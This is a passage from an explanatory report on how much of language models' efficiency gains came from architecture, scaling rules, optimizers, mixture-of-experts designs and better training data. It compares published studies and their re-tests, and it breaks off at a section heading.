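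Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the parameter adjustments as training proceeds. A model does best when the schedule finishes at the end of its run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models, so a loss recorded partway through a run was higher than a shorter run with a matching schedule would have reached. Most of the runs by Kaplan and colleagues also used much smaller models, many below 100 million parameters.

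DeepMind tested the new rule at full size. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The team used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was cheaper to run than Gopher and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, over seven points higher than Gopher did.

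The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. Its logic comes from the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

The best split of a fixed compute budget is reached when shifting a little compute between parameters and data makes no difference, which happens when p·A/N^p = q·B/D^q. If p and q are equal, the best ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/p), whatever the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this and notes that the ratio is 20 if p is 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A.

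*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reports that others have confirmed the rule of growing model size and training data at equal rates, but that the best ratio of data to model size is lower when the data is of higher quality. Developers also deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule calls for, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), because a small model costs less each time someone uses it.

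Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula is true and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. There is almost no waste at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it grows to a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The gain from correcting Kaplan's rule therefore grows with compute, even though the network stays the same.

These figures probably overstate what real developers saved. For Gopher's budget, Kaplan's rule recommends about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, a far more lopsided split than DeepMind used. The Chinchilla formula implies that Gopher used about 4 times more compute than necessary, and that a model built to Kaplan's rule would have used 14 times more than necessary. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge they don't know which rule most developers followed.

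### Rebuilding the gain from 2012 to 2023

They then combined their measurements into an estimate for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the gain in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, using Kaplan's split | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-invariant improvements | 2.6 | 12% |
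| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. Most of the remaining 2.6-fold gain comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The researchers took the 2-fold figure for these models from earlier studies instead of testing it.

These numbers come from the latest version of the paper. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026 gave a total of 6,930-fold, with close to 90% from scale-dependent changes. When MIT FutureTech, the laboratory behind the work, announced the first version, it reported a share of 91%, extrapolated to a larger training run typical of 2025. The share has barely changed between versions, but the total for 2023 has halved, so the total deserves less weight.

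A total of 3,360-fold over 11 years is 2.1-fold per year, compared with the 2.8-fold implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate. It leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold figure unexplained. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens), many small unmeasured improvements and errors in the fitted slopes could each account for some of this gap. Because the 22,000-fold figure is itself an extrapolation, coming within a factor of 6.5 of it is only weak confirmation of either number.

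At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same method gives only about a 20-fold total gain. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the steady growth in transistors per chip, would deliver in ten years. For developers at that scale, cheaper hardware may have mattered more than better algorithms.

### Progress relative to what?

As the steeper recipe showed, a scale-dependent gain has no single rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues report that when the compute for mixture-of-experts transformers grows 4.1-fold per year, the models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% per year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token, stays at 2-fold.

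A forecast that extends a historical rate of progress therefore needs to state the baseline used to measure that rate. Steady gains over a 2012 design don't imply that next year's recipe will improve on this year's, and knowing the gain over LSTMs doesn't help a developer choose between current recipes.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in the scaling experiment took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, by the 6ND rule. The 2023 estimate is for a run about 65,000 times larger, so it depends on both fitted lines staying straight for nearly five orders of magnitude beyond the experiment.

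Small errors in slope greatly change the estimated gain over that distance. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. If the lines keep their measured height at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. If the coefficients stay fixed, it ranges from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, although this also changes the losses within the measured range. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the total gain in every case.

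The statistical uncertainty on each exponent is only about 0.001, but that doesn't include errors from poor tuning or an unrepresentative baseline. Switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of the network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. A similar oversight that raised loss more at larger sizes would change the exponent. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs.

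The choice of LSTM is a further weakness. Gundlach and colleagues used a single-layer network of a kind available in 2012 and enlarged it by making the layer wider. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the table that stores a list of numbers for each token takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters. That leaves about 1.2 million for processing the text, compared with about 16 million in the largest transformer. The LSTM's shallow slope may be partly due to this split. When they tried the obvious remedy of adding a second layer, the results were worse at every size.

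The total also depends on which model's budget the comparison starts from. Their formal definition of the gain starts from the older method's budget, but the fitted lines reproduce the 2023 figures only if the transformer has the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The retro transformer's advantage over the LSTM, with Chinchilla's split, is then about 1,300-fold. If the LSTM has the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, the same lines give about 230-fold.

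Earlier studies disagree about how much architecture affects the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite Droppo and Elibol (2021), who found that transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech, and Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that architecture made little difference to the exponent. There is fairly good evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute within the range tested, but the size of that advantage by 2023 is uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

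### Two other comparisons

Sanderson and colleagues estimated the transformer's efficiency gain from the training compute reported in the original transformer paper, which tested models on translation. The smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the competing system took 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. The larger transformer took 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed about as well as a system that took 1.2 × 10²¹, about 52 times as much. They concluded that the gain was 20- to 50-fold.

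This is close to the 29-fold gap in the scaling experiment and somewhat below the extrapolated 77-fold for 2017, but the comparisons differ. The rival in the 52-fold case was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks, so its total covers more than one training run. It also used convolutions, which process neighbouring words together, rather than an LSTM.

Sanderson and colleagues added components to small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They expected some changes to help equally at every size and others to help only at larger scales.

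| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to help equally at every size: | | |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Expected to need scale: | | |
| Sparse attention (each token looks at only some earlier ones) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (parts of the attention operation share data) | 0.67 | 0.93 |

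The two changes expected to need scale did improve with size, though neither broke even. The combined gain from the changes expected to work equally well at every size fell by nearly half in the larger model. Taken at face value, this result means that those changes also depend on scale, but help less as models grow. However, two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and every run stopped after 50,000 steps, far short of the roughly 600,000 that the full-size model needs. The combined gains were within about 6% of the product of the separate gains, so the large shortfall that Gundlach and colleagues measured is not a general rule.

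A much larger experiment shows that the comparison depends heavily on which LSTM is used. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with the xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that can process a whole passage in parallel during training. They trained 672 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP per run. The xLSTM had the lower loss for a given amount of compute across almost the whole range, which includes the level that Gundlach and colleagues could reach only by extrapolation.

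Beck and colleagues attribute the result to the xLSTM's memory operation, which needs less compute than attention, especially on long passages, so the same compute budget can train a larger network. Their main comparison used passages of 8,192 tokens, a length at which attention needs a lot of compute, and they measured loss but not performance on practical tasks. The team includes Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, and several members work at NXAI, a company that develops the xLSTM. Even so, the result is evidence that the shallow slope of the 2012 design is not a limit on every network that reads with a running memory.

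### Dividing the credit

We can use the fitted laws to repeat the imaginary laboratory exercise for the real transition. If a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10¹⁷ FLOP to a modern transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, reducible loss falls from 2.88 to 0.76. Measured in loss, the order of the changes makes little difference to the transformer's share of that improvement, which is 29% if the architecture changes first and 26% if compute increases first.

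The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM is much larger at greater training scale. At 10¹⁷ FLOP, switching from an LSTM to a transformer is equivalent to a 14-fold increase in compute. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need about 3,600 times as much compute to match the transformer. The change in architecture is the same in both cases, and most of the difference between the two gains comes from the larger scale of the second run.

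The larger run also depended on the invention of the transformer. An LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP would only have matched a transformer trained with about 3.6 × 10¹⁹, so a developer who stayed with LSTMs would have had much less reason to spend the money. The run would also have been slow, because an LSTM has to process each passage in order. It is therefore a mistake to credit the transformer's full gain to algorithms and the growth in budgets separately to compute, because neither would have been the same without the other.

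Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) shows the size of the problem using figures from an earlier version of the paper. As compute grew, efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. If compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have improved 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

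According to the same analysis, this estimate of the scale-dependent share may still be too low, because later studies suggest that the benefit of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One of these studies estimates a 7-fold benefit at 10²² FLOP, while the reconstruction uses a constant 2-fold benefit. If the 7-fold figure were used instead and counted as scale-dependent, the scale-dependent share of the logarithmic gain would rise from 88% to about 97%.

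Forethought also argues that compute affects whether anyone notices an invention. In small runs, a transformer can be hard to tell apart from a well-tuned rival, but at 2026 training budgets even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. If nobody had published the transformer in 2017, growing budgets would probably have made it, or something like the xLSTM, easier to find.

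## Do proposed architecture changes hold up when they are tested fairly?

The transformer was an unusually large improvement. Most published changes to a network's design bring much smaller gains, and the evidence for each is usually an experiment in which its inventors found that it beat an older design. Several teams have re-run such comparisons under equal conditions. Most of the gains shrank or disappeared, but a few of the changes held up and are now common in large models.

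### Tuned LSTMs against newer designs

*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) is an early re-test of this kind. It compared the LSTM, which dates from 1997, with two newer recurrent networks whose reported results were better. One was the recurrent highway network, which passes each word through several processing steps. The other was the NAS cell, which came from an automated search through thousands of candidates.

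Earlier papers had chosen the learning rate, the amount of dropout and other settings in different ways. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of parameters and let the same automatic tuner look for each design's best settings. They scored the networks by perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. A model with a perplexity of 60 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words. These are the results on the Penn Treebank:

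| Design | Best earlier result at a similar size | After equal tuning (24 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The oldest design moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues think this is probably because the inventors of the newer networks had already tuned them carefully, so further tuning helped them less.

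It is safer to say that the LSTM tied with the NAS cell than that it won. The best LSTM had four layers, but the researchers tried the NAS cell with only one. With one layer each, their perplexities were 59.5 and 59.7. Retraining the same network from different random starting values changed perplexity by about 0.4, and the researchers trusted only gaps of 1.0 or more.

Settings affected scores more than design did on Wikitext-2, a text collection about twice as large as the Penn Treebank. A one-layer LSTM scored 76.3 with settings copied from the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2 (lower is better). The NAS cell, also tuned for Wikitext-2, scored 69.8. A researcher who tuned the NAS cell but copied the LSTM's settings would have wrongly concluded that the NAS cell was far better.

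Tuning one LSTM this thoroughly took about 1,500 training runs. A grid of five values for each of six settings would take 15,625 runs (the paper says nearly 8,000, which is 6^5 instead of 5^6).

### Transformer changes in another codebase

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) asked why practitioners had adopted so few of the many changes to the transformer proposed since 2017. They rewrote the changes in one codebase at Google and trained each version on about 34 billion tokens of web text, keeping either the parameter count or the number of operations close to the baseline's. They also kept the baseline's settings, except that two variants used a different optimizer.

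| Version | Final loss | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline transformer | 1.838 | 223 | 3.50 |
| Gated activation (SwiGLU) | 1.789 | 223 | 3.53 |
| Simpler normalisation (RMS norm) | 1.821 | 223 | 3.68 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 1.821 | 232 | 2.24 |
| Switch Transformer (a mixture of experts) | 1.758 | 1,100 | 3.18 |
| Evolved Transformer | 1.863 | 217 | 3.09 |
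| Dynamic convolution | 2.047 | 257 | 2.65 |
| Universal Transformer | 2.053 | 84 | 0.88 |

Of the 51 variants in the full results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and only ten beat it by more than 0.015. Five of those ten are versions of the gated activation, in which one set of numbers controls how much of another set passes through. The other successes tended to use more parameters, run more slowly or come from the codebase the team used for the test.

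Coding errors could explain these results, so the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques. The six who replied all confirmed that the reimplementation was correct. Unsuitable settings are harder to rule out. To check for them, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two did better than the team's first attempt, and the best reached an early loss of 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182.

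Narang and colleagues argue that a useful change shouldn't depend heavily on its settings. The LSTM results count against this, since changing the settings alone shifted scores by ten points. Testing with fixed settings shows whether a change helps when added to an existing recipe without retuning, while tuning each design separately shows the best it can achieve. Most gains were small under both methods, which makes the result more credible than either study would alone.

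In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, a Tencent team (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer ideas and larger models. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter baseline and 19 modified versions on 23 billion tokens each, then compared average scores on 12 tests. Six modified versions scored clearly above the baseline, seven were within its normal variation and six were clearly worse. After a correction for the number of comparisons, only two of the six gains remained statistically significant.

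One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed with 3 billion parameters. All three training attempts diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,500, meaning that the numbers inside the network grew until the program could no longer compute with them.

At 3 billion parameters, all seven promising changes that completed training stayed ahead of the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. But Zhao and colleagues trained that baseline only once, so an unlucky run would have made all seven changes look better than they were. The ranking also differed between model sizes, with the best change at 1.2 billion parameters coming sixth of the seven at 3 billion.

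A change that failed in the Tencent team's tests may still help elsewhere. The team tested a reduced form of one method, hyper-connections, and the inventors of two of the worst-performing changes had reported benefits in much larger mixture-of-experts models.

### Rankings that change with size

A comparison at one size can miss a change that helps only small models or only large ones. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the loss for five of them. Operations per step are similar across most rows.

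| Size | Ordinary transformer | With gated activation | Evolved Transformer | Lightweight convolution | Performer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.35 | 2.45 | 2.50 | 2.88 |
| Small | 2.02 | 1.97 | 2.04 | 2.10 | 2.44 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.23 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.76 | 2.16 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.75 | – |

Lightweight convolution, which mixes only neighbouring words, performs almost as well as the transformer at the smallest size but much worse at the largest. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, is slightly better than the transformer at the smallest size but worse at the largest, despite using 12% more operations at the XL size. The Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation, barely improves from the base size to the large size.

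Even the gated activation, one of the few changes that had passed the earlier test, lost its lead at the XL size, though it still scored higher there on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The ordinary transformer improved most steeply with compute of all ten architectures, but others beat it at particular sizes.

Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, so the large ones had little training for their size. A different balance between model size and training data might change the slopes. The results still show that an architecture's rank at one size is weak evidence of its rank at another.

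### Older image networks with newer training

Image recognition has a similar history. For years the standard design was the convolutional network, which scans an image with small pattern detectors. ResNet, published in 2015, is the best-known example. Later designs scored higher on ImageNet, the main test of photograph classification, but they usually also used new training methods.

Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting ResNets*, applied the newer training methods to the old network. These methods raised a 200-layer ResNet's accuracy from 79.0% to 82.2% without changing its design. Two small design changes then raised it to 83.4%. Training methods accounted for 3.2 of the 4.4 points gained, although the split could differ if the design changes were made first.

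The individual steps also show why testing one change at a time can mislead. Training for 350 passes over the images instead of 90 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, because the network began to memorise its examples. Adding dropout, a method for limiting memorisation, to the final layer lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points only after the team reduced weight decay, another such method, which pulls parameters towards zero. If the team had judged dropout before reducing weight decay, they would have discarded it.

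With a better rule for enlarging the network, the updated ResNets matched the accuracy of EfficientNets, a newer family of designs, while running 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPU chips. Bello and colleagues used a training method very similar to the one used for EfficientNets, so training alone doesn't explain the advantage.

Vision transformers then displaced convolutional networks in much of the field. Many researchers believed that convolutional networks worked well on modest datasets but couldn't compete on billions of images. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) compared NFNets, a family of convolutional networks, trained on about 4 billion labelled images, with published results for vision transformers.

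| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Training time, newer chip (core hours) | Training time, older chip (core hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | 90.3% | 110,000 | 250,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | 90.45% | 280,000 | over 500,000 |

The convolutional network, NFNet, and its closest rivals need similar numbers of hours on both chips. NFNet needs slightly fewer on the newer chip, for which its developers had optimised it, and slightly more on the older one. (The paper lists 250 hours for NFNet on the older chip, evidently a misprint for 250,000.)

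The comparison isn't fully controlled. Smith and colleagues estimated several of the training times and did not retrain the vision transformers, whose developers had used a slightly smaller image collection.

*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) takes its result as support for Sutton's bitter lesson, arguing that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" model. But that phrase covers a lot of design work, since it means a network that is expressive enough and through which training signals flow stably. NFNet met that standard in 2021, and the original ResNet was a weak rival to vision transformers. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) also describes a convolutional network that competes with vision transformers, after combining design choices that others had examined separately. These results show that convolution itself wasn't the obstacle, but not that a design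 from 2015 would have done as well.

### Why published gains shrink

Luck accounts for part of the pattern. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the same baseline with different random starting values, its average score varied with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. With that much variation, if a researcher tested 19 worthless changes once each, the best would on average score about 0.4 points above the baseline. If each test had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Journals and conferences are unlikely to publish the other 18 results, so others would read only about the lucky one.

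Unequal tuning has a similar effect, even when researchers act in good faith. They try many settings while getting a new method to work, then compare it with a baseline that uses settings from an old paper. This gives the new method many chances to score well but the baseline only one.

A method's performance can also depend on implementation details that its mathematical description leaves out, such as the numerical precision, the chip or the number of examples processed at once. A gain that is real at the model size where its inventor measured it can still shrink as models grow.

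All these problems appear in research on optimizers, which now has some of the most careful re-tests.

### The case of Muon

An optimizer works from the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which to move that parameter to reduce the loss. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, treats each parameter separately. It keeps a running average m of the parameter's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It then updates the parameter w by

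w ← w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here η is the learning rate, λ sets the weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v keeps step sizes similar even when one parameter's gradients are much larger than another's.

Most parameters are stored in large tables, or matrices, and Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, which can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of independent directions and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, which sets all the strengths close to 1 so that a few directions don't dominate the update. It computes this approximation with five rounds of matrix multiplication because calculating UVᵀ exactly would be slow.

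Inventors of new optimizers have often claimed that their methods train a model 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such optimizers against a carefully tuned AdamW on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The models were trained on one to eight times the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends.

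Many of the claims relied on weak baselines. Several earlier papers had borrowed a training recipe from GPT-3, and changing only AdamW's learning rate in that recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. That speedup is as large as most of the advertised gains. Copying settings between optimizers also made comparisons unfair, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW.

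No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline. The fastest ones, including Muon, all worked on whole matrices. Their speedup fell from 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion. Rankings could also change during a run as the learning rate fell, so comparing optimizers before the end of a run might give the wrong ranking.

Independent teams still disagree about details such as how optimizers rank. Wen and colleagues report that another group found two variance-reducing optimizers ahead of Muon, and they attribute most of the difference in results to batch size, the amount of text processed before each adjustment to the model. The other group's best-tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per adjustment, while those of Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000.

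Later evidence doesn't fit a steady decline in proportion to the logarithm of model size, which would make the speedup disappear before models reached 3 billion parameters. The follow-up study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), again measured about a 10% speedup for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. But a variant that holds the overall size of each matrix fixed was 20–30% faster, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, the variant finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both by hand.

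Larger claims still circulate. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work that found Muon roughly twice as compute-efficient as AdamW for models with several billion parameters. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train its Kimi K2 model. Adoption doesn't settle whether the gain is 2-fold or 1.1-fold, because even a 1.1-fold speedup would save about $9 million on a $100 million training run.

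*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a proposed improvement to Muon that varies weight decay during training, and found that an untuned baseline had exaggerated the method's benefit about tenfold. The small benefit that remained after tuning grew with model size, but the trend is based on three sizes, and the largest model used only 15 million parameters per token.

The result also depends on whether researchers equalise data or training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on a single chip. Muon's final loss was 5–7% lower than AdamW's when both used the same text, but AdamW was ahead for most of the run when both had the same number of minutes. Muon was slower because its extra matrix multiplications took over half of the training time. Cutting the five rounds of multiplication to three saved 22% of the time on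 the larger model with little harm. This overhead is much smaller in large runs, and Wen and colleagues put it below 10% with good software.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts is the clearest example of a change that lasted. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token passes through the same block of parameters after attention. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such blocks, called experts, and a small network called a router that scores them for each token. The layer runs only the k highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs in proportion to the scores:

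output = Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), over the k chosen experts

Here x is the list of numbers for the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(x) is its score. Since only the parameters that a token uses count towards training compute, a developer can add experts to store more knowledge while increasing the operations per token by almost nothing.

Google's Switch Transformer, which routes each token to one expert, had the lowest loss of the 51 variants in the 2021 re-test. Tay and colleagues' results show how its advantage changes with size. Interpolating between their ordinary transformers gives the number of operations an ordinary transformer would need to match the Switch Transformer's loss.

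| Switch Transformer | Loss | Operations (paper's units) | Operations for an ordinary transformer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.01 | 3.25 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| Small | 1.85 | 4.63 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Base | 1.66 | 12.7 | 23 | 1.8 |
| Large | 1.56 | 23.0 | 44 | 1.9 |

These gains are close to the 2-fold figure that Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier work, but they grow with model size. The next size up, with about 30 billion parameters, did worse than the large model. Tay and colleagues say they scaled it up poorly and advise readers to discount its results.

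Later designs use more and smaller experts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) uses over 300 trained models to measure how much compute the mixture-of-experts design saves. The researchers fitted a formula to the results and used it to design a model with 17.5 billion parameters, which they found to be more than 7 times as compute-efficient as an equivalent ordinary transformer. They made the prediction before training this model, so the result is stronger evidence than a formula fitted to past results.

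Not every study finds that the advantage grows. According to *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026), one 2022 study found diminishing returns from experts as models grew, and another found that the benefit fell sharply beyond 256 experts. The first study used a fixed amount of data, so its larger models may have had too little text to train all their experts. If so, the gain depends on increasing the data along with model size.

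### Cheaper attention and hybrids

Other lasting changes reduce the memory and computation that attention needs. Attention compares the current token's query (which represents the information relevant to it) with each earlier token's key (which represents the information that token contains). It then uses the resulting scores to blend the earlier tokens' values (the information they pass on). The model therefore has to store every earlier key and value, and each new token takes more computation than the last.

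Linear attention replaces this growing list with a table S of fixed size. In its simplest form,

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ and outputₜ = qₜᵀSₜ

where q, k and v are the query, key and value. Each token adds its information to the table, and the next token reads the table instead of the whole list. The cost per token stays constant, but information from different tokens overlaps, so the model can't always recover one exact earlier detail. Linear attention is therefore a recurrent network in the same broad sense as an LSTM.

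A hybrid model uses full attention in some layers and linear attention in the rest. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) says the aim is to make the model more efficient to run while keeping its ability to look things up in long passages. *FG²-GDN* (2026) explains that Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Kimi Linear's full-attention layers compress the keys and values they store, a method DeepSeek introduced.

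The saving depends mainly on the length of the passage. In a transformer of width d, a typical layer has about 12d² parameters and so needs about 24d² operations per token to make a prediction. Attention to n earlier tokens needs another 4nd. The ratio of the two is n/(6d). With a width of 4,096, and ignoring the small cost of updating the table, a hybrid with three linear layers for each full one gives these savings:

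| Earlier tokens | Attention's share of operations | Operations saved by the hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 4% | 3% |
| 8,192 | 25% | 19% |
| 131,072 | 84% | 63% |

The hybrid also stores keys and values in only a quarter of its layers, which cuts that part of its memory by 75%.

These savings count as progress only if the model stays equally good. The Performer, which is also a form of linear attention, scaled badly, though more recent recurrent designs do better, as the xLSTM results showed. Loss may also understate the damage. Zhao and colleagues tested two changes to how attention sets its weights, and both finished with a loss only 2–3% above the baseline, but their average test scores fell by 6 and 16 percentage points. A fair test of more efficient attention therefore has to include long passages and tasks that depend on finding particular details.

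### What a count of operations leaves out

Defenders of architecture research can reasonably argue that these mostly disappointing results understate the value of many changes. Such changes make a larger, longer or cheaper training run possible without reducing the operations needed for a given loss, and compute-equivalent gains measured in small experiments capture little of that benefit.

Training stability is the clearest case of a result that changes with model size. The standard transformer now rescales its numbers before each operation instead of afterwards, a change for which Gundlach and colleagues measured a 1.87-fold gain in a tiny model. HybridNorm goes back to rescaling afterwards in half of each layer. A 24-layer model with HybridNorm scored above the baseline, but a wider 28-layer model diverged in every run. Compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated in such cases, because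 it assumes that the old method would reach the target with enough compute, and a run that diverges never reaches it.

HybridNorm might have trained successfully with a lower learning rate, since Zhao and colleagues used the same settings for every model. In that case, the old order would slow training rather than make it fail completely. Even so, the small experiment probably understates the newer order's benefit in a deep network.

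*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme version of this relationship, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Once algorithms get ahead, further inventions have no effect until compute budgets catch up. In such a model, extra chips also add nothing while compute is ahead, until someone finds a design that can use them.

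Few controlled experiments measure this enabling effect at the scale where it should matter most. Researchers would have to train the old design at full size, show that it fails, and check that no simple adjustment would fix the problem.

Counting operations can also make a change look better than it is. A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its experts, including those a given token doesn't use, and the chips spend time sending tokens to the right expert. In the 2021 re-test, the Switch Transformer had five times as many parameters as the baseline and completed 9% fewer steps per second. *Towards Greater Leverage* acknowledges that memory and communication can dominate practical efficiency when training is spread over many chips. Its 7-fold figure leaves out both, so a developer who has to pay for them would save less than it suggests.

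## How much of the gain credited to algorithms came from better data?

The architecture experiments above trained competing networks on the same text, so they couldn't measure any benefit from better text. Studies of published models include that benefit in their estimates of algorithmic progress.

### How training text improved

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Early collections used very little of the web. OpenWebText, which matches most of what GPT-2 learned from, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and compared ways to turn them into a training set. They kept the training recipe fixed at each model size and averaged scores over 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

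A program first has to separate the text of a page from its menus and code. Models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 24.1 and 24.5 when dedicated tools extracted their training text, but 20.7 with the text files that Common Crawl supplies. The next step, deduplication, removes repeated passages, which reduces memorisation and makes the data more varied.

Filtering made the largest difference. The best filter was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half good text and half random web pages, then kept the 10% of the collection that looked most like the good text. The choice of good examples mattered a great deal. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when the examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, but 35.7 when they were Wikipedia articles. Human judgements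 of quality were of little use in finding good training text.

These are the results for 7-billion-parameter models trained on about 138 billion tokens:

| Collection | Average score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline (the team's own) | 44.1 |

The last increase may be slightly overstated, since the same filter scored 41.0 in the earlier test and 44.1 here. DCLM-Baseline still beat FineWeb-Edu when FineWeb-Edu had twice as many tokens, which implies a compute-equivalent gain of more than 2 over another carefully filtered collection.

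Li and colleagues also compared their 7-billion-parameter model with Meta's Llama 2 of the same size, which took seven times more compute. Whether their model matched Llama 2 with less compute depended on the test. It scored 50.8% on MMLU against Llama 2's 45.8%, but was slightly behind on the 22-task average, at 48.9 against 49.2, and further behind on the full set of 53 tasks, at 31.8 against 34.1.

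### The claim that data did most of the work

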